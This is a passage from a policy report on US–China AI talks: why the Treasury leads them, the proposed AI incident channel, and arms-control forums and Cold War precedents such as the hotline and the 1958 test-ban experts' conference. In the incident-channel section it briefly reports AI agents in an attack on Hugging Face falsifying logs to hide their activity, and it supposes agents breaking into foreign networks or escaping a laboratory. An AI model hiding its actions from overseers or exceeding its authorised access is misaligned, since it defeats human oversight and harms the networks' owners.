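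The two governments began with different terms, AI and SI, which could cause a practical problem later. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people. By that definition, a fraud ring's use of an ordinary chatbot would be an AI incident but not an SI incident. The White House treats SI as another word for AI, so it probably didn't intend this distinction. But an official who has to decide quickly whether to send a warning would need a single definition.

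The United States and China made the AI commitments alongside many others. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two sides extended the trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. CBS News reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The AI incident channel was a separate item, so it is unclear whether a warning about AI would reach defence officials.

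ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credits the meeting with launching the AI dialogue but lists technology competition among the questions it left unresolved. The next day, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he did not want to open up its technology. His remarks are compatible with an exchange of warnings but harder to reconcile with any joint work that would require American laboratories to show how their models function.

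### The round due in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that he expected the meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times quoted him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In the same speech he described the Board of Trade and a similar Board of Investment.

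Trump and Xi met on 19 November, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside Trump. Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

It is less clear what happened to the separate round for officials. Before the summit, by most accounts, it was expected during or close to the Shenzhen meetings. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, said both governments had confirmed a later date, 27 November. It also said American and Chinese teams were working out the agenda and the list of participants, partly online, within the trade consultations. Nobody has publicly confirmed that officials met on that day, or who attended. If they did not meet, the promised November exchange consisted of whatever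 the two presidents said about AI during their hour together.

### Why the Treasury leads

A finance ministry was not the obvious choice to lead these talks, and observers have offered several explanations for why one did. The explanations are compatible, but some fit the dates and the list of participants better than others.

The simplest explanation is that Bessent was already negotiating with China. Trump had given him authority over the trade talks, and according to Asia Society the AI dialogue grew out of those talks. The record supports this explanation well, since Bessent and He Lifeng led both the trade consultations and the September session on AI. It also explains why China chose He, who oversees its trade negotiations with the United States and so was Bessent's established counterpart. Bessent also has a long-standing personal interest in AI.

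The subject of the talks would explain why the Treasury has a seat but not why it leads, though some observers point to it as the reason. In May Bessent wanted to stop criminals and other non-state actors from obtaining powerful models, which they could use to attack banks, and a treasury has good reason to worry about financial stability. But banks are one target among many, and the Treasury has no special knowledge of biological weapons or runaway agents. If the subject had decided who led, an agency with expertise in agents should have gained influence when agents became more prominent on the agenda in September, but the Treasury kept the lead.

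Bessent's role in the AI talks predates the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which another explanation credits because it gave the Treasury a cybersecurity role. He was already presenting the talks as an achievement in mid-May. The order may have strengthened his claim to them, although Asia Society describes national security agencies as leading its main task, a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks.

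The leaders' need for results is a more convincing explanation for the timing of the talks than for the Treasury's role in them. The presidents met three times in seven months and needed something to announce each time. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports analysts' view that Trump had few concrete gains to show from the three meetings. An incident channel suited such a summit because neither side had to make concessions on tariffs or chips. However, a State Department diplomat could have negotiated the same channel. The need for results helps explain the Treasury's role only because Bessent and He Lifeng prepared the September summit and so had the last chance to agree on something before the presidents met.

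Finally, nobody else in Washington was clearly in charge of the issue. The State Department's envoy for emerging technology had gone, and David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, had left that post in March. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House unit that coordinates cyber defence, tried to become the lead agency on frontier models and helped to draft the June order, but Asia Society judges that it has much less influence than the Treasury, which is close to the president. Bessent had the president's support and a meeting already scheduled with the Chinese.

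Together, Bessent's control of the trade talks and the lack of a strong rival best explain why Washington put the AI talks in the trade channel. The evidence is circumstantial because it rests on dates and attendance, not on a record of Trump's decision. Still, it suggests that Washington did not choose the trade forum by comparing its merits for AI with those of other forums.

### Who can test models and who can decide

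The placement matters because of the expertise–authority gap, which Asia Society finds in both governments.

The American body with the most experience testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but it can neither license a model nor stop its release. CAISI also lacks political protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, a company in dispute with the administration. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they carried out the executive order.

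CAISI would also be an awkward partner for Chinese officials because it has assessed Chinese companies' models, and American politicians use such assessments. Its staff have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, has far more power and substantial AI expertise. It will insist on a major part in judging frontier models. But it can hardly explain its methods to a country it spies on, and Asia Society does not consider it a natural participant in early talks. Secrecy would also limit the exchange of testing practices that Bessent has promised China. Under the June order, developers can volunteer a model up to 30 days before release so that agencies can measure its cyber abilities against a benchmark. Because that benchmark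 is classified, American officials could not tell China what level of cyberattack ability their government treats as dangerous.

Nuclear risks might be easier to discuss. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants other countries or terrorists to gain that ability, so Asia Society suggests weapons of mass destruction as a possible early subject for technical exchange, although the details of such tests are secret too.

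The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability would be the natural choice to handle the military side of AI talks. Asia Society doubts that an arms-control approach would work for testing and releasing commercial models, because so much money depends on those models. The Treasury's position is almost the reverse of CAISI's. Bessent can speak for the president, but his department has rarely had much to do with AI, and his small staff would have to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

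China's foreign ministry represents the country in international AI talks and can state general principles, but it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the ministries that manage AI at home. It relies on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua University. The commerce ministry has more influence because it administers export controls and other trade measures, but the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, can overrule it in sensitive cases. Neither ministry can commit the military or the security services.

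The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, has direct power over AI companies. It requires developers to register generative AI services and submit large language models for security assessment. Its reports can also reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above it. But the CAC is mainly concerned with controlling information, and its director is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. It has no special responsibility for frontier risks such as loss of control over AI.

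China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, not a government agency. Its founders presented it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025. The listing restricts the academy's access to American technology and would complicate official work with it. CnAISDA appears to have good relations with leading Chinese developers, but its experts do not work with them as closely as CAISI's do with American firms.

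The two sides are hard to pair because they differ in form. A CAISI employee speaks for a government office, even if a weak one, while a scientist from a CnAISDA member may know as much about models but cannot make commitments for Beijing. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate testing in a few of the network's members and give those members more power. A shared document could make the technical work easier to start. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and grades risks by severity. American testers could compare its categories with their own before either government agreed to anything more.

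The trade channel has involved higher-ranking officials than the Geneva talks did. A foreign ministry department led for China in 2024, and a vice-premier with a seat on the Politburo did in 2026. Whether the trade channel has also brought in more expertise is much less certain. Published accounts of the New York session name only Bessent and Greer on the American side. Bessent could make up for the Treasury's lack of expertise by bringing CAISI staff to later sessions, and he could still lead the talks. But someone would have to decide which agencies attend, and the agencies differ on what the talks are for.

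Better staffing would not guarantee progress, and Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, a stronger technical team would add little for now. It would matter more once the two governments wanted to carry out a specific agreement, the first of which will be the incident channel.

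### The incident channel

The two governments have published little about how the incident channel would work. Nearly all other information about it comes from outside experts describing what it would need. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each government would tell the other.

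Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA proposed several triggers. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, thinks a likely one is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would expect the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as a hospital forced to close after an AI system accidentally launched a cyberattack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She would want both leaders to be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly vital systems.

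Triolo's trigger could apply to any break-in by an agent, even one that did no damage. A busy laboratory might cause many of those, and the operators could then miss an urgent message among routine ones. Chan's trigger would keep the number of messages small, but a government would have to wait until it knew how bad the harm was. That delay would be dangerous when the channel is needed most, while the victim is still trying to find out whether it is under deliberate attack. To avoid the delay, a government could send a short early notice on weak evidence and a fuller report later.

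Sisson's distinction also raises a problem. A government has a reason to report an accident at one of its laboratories, because it wants the other side to know that it did not order any resulting attack, but it has no such reason to announce an attack of its own. The channel can carry honest warnings about accidents and criminals, but the receiving government would still have to ask whether a reported accident was a cover story. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, finds it unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

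A government has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. Triolo points out that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could settle a threshold for telling each other. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Shanghai power company's network, the laboratory would have to notice and report it to an American office quickly enough for the report to be useful. Officials there would have to judge whether the case passed the agreed threshold and whether a warning would expose secrets. They would then have to reach a Chinese official who understood the message and could get the power company to act on it.

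A failure at any of these stages would stop or delay the warning, and failures at the laboratory are the hardest to fix through diplomacy. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company whose agents do this may not know for some time that its system is responsible, and a reporting law cannot make it disclose what it has not discovered. The receiving side might well detect the intrusion first, so the channel should also let a victim ask, for example, whether the other government recognises an agent inside the victim's network.

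Neither government has said who would send or receive the messages. Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the United States, CAISI fits that description. It has the knowledge but cannot order companies to report. The Treasury could reach the president quickly, but it would need others to judge whether a log file showed an accident. China could choose the CAC, which has authority over companies and works with the national computer emergency team. China would then have to connect a domestic regulator to a channel that trade officials negotiated.

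The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or an AI-caused market crash would count as an incident. A stolen model is a particularly difficult case because the American government might suspect China of the theft, and the channel would then carry an accusation rather than a warning about a shared danger. The two governments also have to protect the information they receive, since a message about a break-in may identify a weakness that the other side could exploit before the victim has repaired it. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful even when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on protecting such information.

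### What the trade channel has produced

By late November 2026, the two governments had used the trade channel to hold one confirmed ministerial discussion of AI, reach an agreement in principle on incidents, and plan a comparison of their testing practices. That is more official contact on AI than they had in the two years after Geneva. The talks had begun to meet what Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers the most realistic short-term goal, a conversation about how each side sees the risks.

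The presidents approved the Board of Trade at the same Beijing summit, but it started later than the AI talks. The AI dialogue began on 20 September, using a meeting that the trade teams were going to hold anyway, while the Board first met on 13 November, by video. Just ten days later, the Board's working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, with product regulation and market access on the agenda, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

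Agriculture is easier than AI, as the consultant George Chen told The Straits Times in Shenzhen, so faster progress on agriculture does not prove that trade officials neglect AI. But each government already has officials who regulate farm products and can carry out an agreement. A group on AI incidents would first have to find officials who could do the same for AI, or create those posts.

The AI talks also depend heavily on a few individuals. Bessent leads them because Trump trusts him with China, and he oversees no agency for frontier models that would continue the work if he left. The special envoy who helped lead the Geneva delegation had an office in the State Department, but even that post did not outlast the administration. A named incident desk on each side, with a budget and a legal duty to answer, would be less exposed to a change of minister, but neither government has announced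 one.

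## Arms-control and military forums

The US–China AI talks are run by trade negotiators, who cannot make promises for either country's armed forces. Governments have discussed military uses of AI elsewhere for more than a decade, in treaty talks in Geneva, at the UN General Assembly, at a series of summits, and in meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers. But the clearest commitments between Washington and Beijing came from meetings between their presidents outside these forums.

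### The autonomous-weapons talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army had adopted them. Campaigners hoped for a similar early ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once switched on.

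France put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, when it chaired the annual meeting and human rights groups had begun to call for a ban. After three years of informal discussion, the members created a group of governmental experts, which any party can join. Diplomats lead most delegations, which also include military officers and lawyers. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Since 2023 it has had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding. Many delegations want the text to ban systems that nobody could use lawfully and to limit the targets, operating area and running time of the rest.

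Disagreement over definitions has caused much of the delay. In 2018 China proposed to prohibit only weapons that are at once lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn new behaviour in the field. Few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop, so China could support this ban and still build almost any autonomous system it found useful.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider a report from the expert group. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russian objections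 to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

They finally gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. That is a small step beyond drafting "elements". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and a diplomat from a country that wants new law called the outcome disappointing but far from the worst possible,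 in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων* (2026).

The members will face the same question in 2028, still under the consensus rule, and nothing in the new mandate makes Russia or the United States more likely to accept binding limits. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing protocols.

Some observers and former officers therefore want governments to prepare a process outside the CCW. The landmine ban is a precedent. In 1996 CCW members agreed only to tighten the rules on anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a full ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might change the behaviour of many armies and put some pressure on the others, but it would probably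 begin without those three states, which worry most about each other's weapons.

### Votes at the General Assembly

No single state can block a resolution in the General Assembly, because a majority is enough to pass it, but the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are not binding. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on them each autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them again some weeks later.

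In 2023 the committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China abstained. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which passed by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The United States and China both voted for it, and Russia and North Korea voted against it. In 2025 another resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. This time the United States and Russia both voted against it, and China abstained again. The October 2026 version was supported by 163 states, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by A News.

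The vote totals barely changed in three years, but the United States reversed its vote. The change of administration probably explains most of the reversal, though the texts also became more demanding. The first was mainly a request for a report from the secretary-general, while the latest is a call to negotiate an instrument.

States were more divided over AI in nuclear command. In 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on its risks by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia both voted against. An opposing vote is weak evidence that a government wants machines to decide on a launch. The United States opposed the resolution even though it had promised three years earlier to keep humans in control of that decision. Nuclear-armed states have long disliked letting the General Assembly discuss how they run their arsenals, and many of their allies tend to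 abstain on such resolutions.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Companies and academics attend alongside defence and foreign ministries. The host prepares a text and each government decides whether to endorse it, so no state has a veto, and endorsement is not legally binding.

About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use of military AI at the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The Dutch organisers had not invited Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, and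 neither the United States nor China was among them.

The Seoul blueprint called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, yet Xi accepted a similar principle in a meeting with Biden two months later, so Beijing must have had another reason for declining. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or it may not have wanted its endorsement to raise the standing of the American allies that had organised the summit. In either case, China's refusal to sign in Seoul was a poor guide to what it would accept in another forum.

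### The five recognised nuclear powers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Since 2009, their officials have met under a rotating chair to discuss nuclear doctrine and ways to lower the risk of war. All five must agree to any joint text. Their best-known statement, from January 2022, affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It did not mention AI. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and contact among the five became more difficult.

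At the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France addressed AI without Russia and China, promising to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, urged Russia and China to make a similar promise. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states made no joint commitment, and China responded only when the American and Chinese presidents took up the matter six months later.

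The forum may still be useful for less visible work, such as defining terms. In 2015 its five members published a shared glossary of nuclear terms produced by a China-led working group. "Human control" also needs a shared definition, because a government could use it to mean either a president weighing the evidence before ordering a launch or an officer confirming a computer's recommendation.

### Two understandings between presidents

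After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is narrower than the one the three Western powers made in 2022, because it covers the decision to launch but not the information used to make it. If an AI system wrongly classified a satellite image as a missile launch and the president ordered a nuclear counterstrike within minutes, the software error would have caused a nuclear war even though a human made the decision, as the Lima statement requires.

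Two years later, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC about a second understanding, which he called one of the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His description of its scope varied during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the last would cover only the order that begins a campaign.

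In the Chinese account of the meeting, which Global Times relayed from Xinhua, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. That account contains none of the versions above and does not mention armed forces. According to the summary in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *Доналд Тръмп: Не подкрепям „независимостта на Тайван“* (2026), Trump named AI, farm products and energy as fields for wider cooperation.

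| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Involvement in major military action |
| Main American source | White House account of the meeting | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese source | Official account with the same commitment | Official account with a general principle of human control |
| Method of checking | None | None announced |

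China may have agreed to what Bessent described but left it out of a short public text. Or Xi may have stated a general principle that Bessent took as a military promise. In that case, American officers in a crisis might count on restraint that their Chinese counterparts had no orders to show.

Trump gave a third version on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not announce their content or a date for negotiations. In WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says such rules would be hard to agree because the technology is difficult, trust is very low, and neither side wants to restrict its own capabilities if it expects the other to carry on.

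TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would first have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Participation can be minimal. If a system proposes 180 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 20 seconds to check each, which is hardly time to do more than press a button. Under the narrowest of Bessent's versions, even that officer would be optional, because a general's approval of the whole operation would count as human involvement. The understanding therefore does not conflict with American opposition to binding rules in Geneva during the same week, where delegates were discussing how a weapon picks its targets after a human has started the operation.

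### The three-power meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met Russian President Vladimir Putin for about 70 minutes, in the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their joint "Declaration toward Peace" covers nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, and limits on international courts. All three governments published nearly the same text, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

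AI was probably not part of the declaration. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI, but no such pledge appears in Ozimek, News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026), or the Chinese account in City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Gulf News may have taken the pledge from the earlier meeting between Trump and Xi, since China's account of that meeting did promise cooperation on AI. The three leaders could also have discussed AI without writing it down. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Trump had promised other leaders earlier that day to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, so he was unlikely to want a clause that looked like regulation.

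The declaration could matter for AI anyway, because it promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. China had resisted three-way nuclear talks for years, mainly because its arsenal is much smaller. The Pentagon estimated its warhead count in the low 600s through 2024, while the United States and Russia have thousands each. A discussion of AI in nuclear command would not require China to limit its warheads or reveal where they are, so it might be an easier first topic than warhead numbers. It would also include Russia, which took part in neither the Lima statement nor the understanding that Bessent described. But the three leaders set no date, level or format for the dialogue.

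### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Both of these Cold War agreements were confidence-building measures, limited steps that lower the chance of misreading the other side. Neither reduced anyone's weapons.

The first direct link between Washington and Moscow came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when written messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments' delegations to a disarmament conference in Geneva signed a memorandum on the link, which opened that August. It connected teleprinters by cable, with a radio circuit in reserve, and the American terminal was in the Pentagon. Each leader wrote in his own language, and written messages left time for careful translation and avoided the misunderstandings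 of a spoken conversation. The crews sent test messages every hour so that they would find any fault before a crisis.

The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, since Soviet ships nearby could have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an attack on Egypt. The message was short, concerned something that Soviet forces could observe, and came from the person who commanded the aircraft.

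A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a secure call between the two defence ministers.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, aimed guns and missile launchers at each other, and sometimes collided. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in two days in the Sea of Japan. The US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required ships to stay well clear of each other, avoid simulating attacks, and use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. The navies also agreed to exchange information about incidents through their attachés and to meet every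 year to review them.

The two navies ran these reviews themselves, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Researchers on this subject use the term "insulation" for a forum's ability to continue when relations on other issues break down. The reviews were only partly insulated. After a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany in March 1985, Washington cut the social events from that year's review in protest and the Soviet side postponed the visit, although the navies later resumed their meetings. The agreement also did not end deliberate confrontation. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right of passage there.

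The agreement lasted partly because both navies had sailors at risk, and partly because it needed no inspectors. Officers on both sides knew what good seamanship looked like, and a captain who saw a Soviet ship come too close could photograph it and present the photograph at the next review.

AI offers some close parallels. The American and Chinese navies could agree on how their uncrewed vessels should keep their distance when they meet at sea, signal that no crew is aboard, and hand control to an operator. Annual reviews could then use recordings of real encounters. The method suits hidden software much less well. A company that finds an AI agent in its network has no comparable recording to show which government is behind it, so the two sides might spend the review arguing about who sent it.

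### For and against arms-control placement

Arms-control officials know how to write commitments that a suspicious rival can check, a skill trade negotiators seldom need. The New START treaty, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and its inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it without learning the weapon's design. The skill is fading, though, because New START inspections stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

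The need for secrecy is another reason to use these forums. An American official cannot describe how AI helps to detect missile launches in a meeting about tariffs, with commercial advisers in the room. Military delegations include staff with security clearances and have established rules for what they may disclose. But secrecy also excludes outside scientists, who might notice a flaw in a proposed safeguard that officers on both sides would miss.

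Perhaps the best reason to use these forums is that security officials would be present. A promise about nuclear command means little until people in defence ministries and military headquarters turn it into orders. For example, Bessent's account of November 2026 and the Chinese one differ on whether the understanding refers to "any" military decision or "major" action. If officers from both sides had drafted it, they would have had to choose between the two wordings before anyone announced it.

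One objection to using arms-control forums for AI safety is that private firms build most frontier models and sell them mainly to civilians. A defence ministry that promises not to connect a model to a missile still cannot promise that a company will test its next model properly. Supporters of these forums can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, under which international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. Industry associations helped to negotiate it, and inspectors agree with each plant on how to protect its trade secrets. But in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty against biological weapons, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. AI laboratories are more like biological facilities than chemical plants, because their equipment is suited to both harmless and harmful work and their most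 valuable secrets are small enough to copy.

AI models are also harder to count than warheads, because a model is a file that someone can duplicate in minutes. Inspectors would learn little from examining a drone, because a software update could switch it overnight from requiring an operator's permission to choosing its own targets. Governments could instead count supporting infrastructure such as large data centers, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. That would show roughly how much computing power a country has, but not whether the country uses it for weapons. To limit the weapons themselves, both sides might have to settle for commitments about training and procedure that each can explain to the other but cannot prove it is keeping.

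Military talks are also easy to stop. China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Cold War naval reviews were more durable, but they dealt with dangers that officers faced every week. A new forum on military AI would have no such routine work at first, so a government could cancel a meeting in protest without losing much.

On these arguments, different risks belong in different forums. Defence officials can make and carry out commitments on nuclear command and encounters between autonomous weapons, because the armed forces own the systems involved. Testing commercial models belongs with people who have authority over companies or access to their work. Accidents are harder to assign to one forum, because an agent that escaped from a laboratory could reach a military network within the hour, and the operator who saw it there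 would not know whether it came from a company or an army. The two governments could require the people who receive warnings through the AI incident channel and the officers who handle military crisis communication to pass warnings to each other at once.

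## Scientific and technical forums

Trade officials and military officers both depend on facts about AI that they cannot establish themselves, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Governments can look for these facts in a scientific forum. The usual plan is for experts from rival countries to agree on the facts first, so that officials have fewer disagreements left to negotiate.

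Every step can go wrong. Experts may fail to agree, or may agree on something that later proves false. Their findings may not address the main dispute, which is often about how much risk a government will accept. Officials may also settle for a deal that doesn't need the findings. The 1958–1963 talks on banning nuclear tests ran into all of these problems.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests had created public pressure for a test ban. The United States wanted a control system before it signed one, while the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. Khrushchev at first refused because he considered a ban a political question rather than a scientific one, but he accepted in May.

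The Soviet government saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the US government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible at all, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers with the American physicists, whereas the Soviet team included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

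The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by the CIA's Herbert Scoville, recounts that Soviet delegates spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the experts succeeded. The West refused, and the discussion became mostly technical. Both sides agreed to look for explosions through sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and seismic waves. These methods worked well for tests in the air and the oceans. Only seismic waves could reveal a deep underground test, and the experts had data from just one contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957.

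The difficulty was telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every distant station first records an upward movement. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations first record a downward movement. The experts wanted a clear reading of this first motion from at least five stations.

The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. American scientists calculated that identifying a one-kiloton explosion, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land stations, and the Soviet side accepted. This network would identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Between 20 and 100 such events a year would remain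 unexplained, and someone would have to visit the sites.

Scoville counted three Soviet political concessions: foreign observers on flights to sample the air over Soviet territory, 15 to 20 staffed control posts inside the country, and the principle of inspection. He concluded that Moscow had no plan to cheat. But the experts left open who would decide whether to inspect. The Western delegates wanted every suspicious unidentified event to trigger an inspection. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. Seismic data couldn't settle the dispute because they were compatible with both rules.

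### How the inspection dispute returned

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a suspension of tests on the basis of the experts' report. Talks began on 31 October. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that new underground tests in Nevada had changed the estimates, and that the agreed network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, soon told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 300.

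The Soviet government refused to consider the Nevada data because the American seismometers were not the type the experts had specified. A second group of experts met in late 1959 and argued about which readings to count. Seismic signals weaken in a "shadow zone" about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion. The Americans included readings from this zone, which made the Nevada explosions look smaller and therefore harder to detect. The Soviet scientists wanted to leave those readings out. The group couldn't write a joint statement, so its report had one annex of shared recommendations and one each for the Soviet, British and American views.

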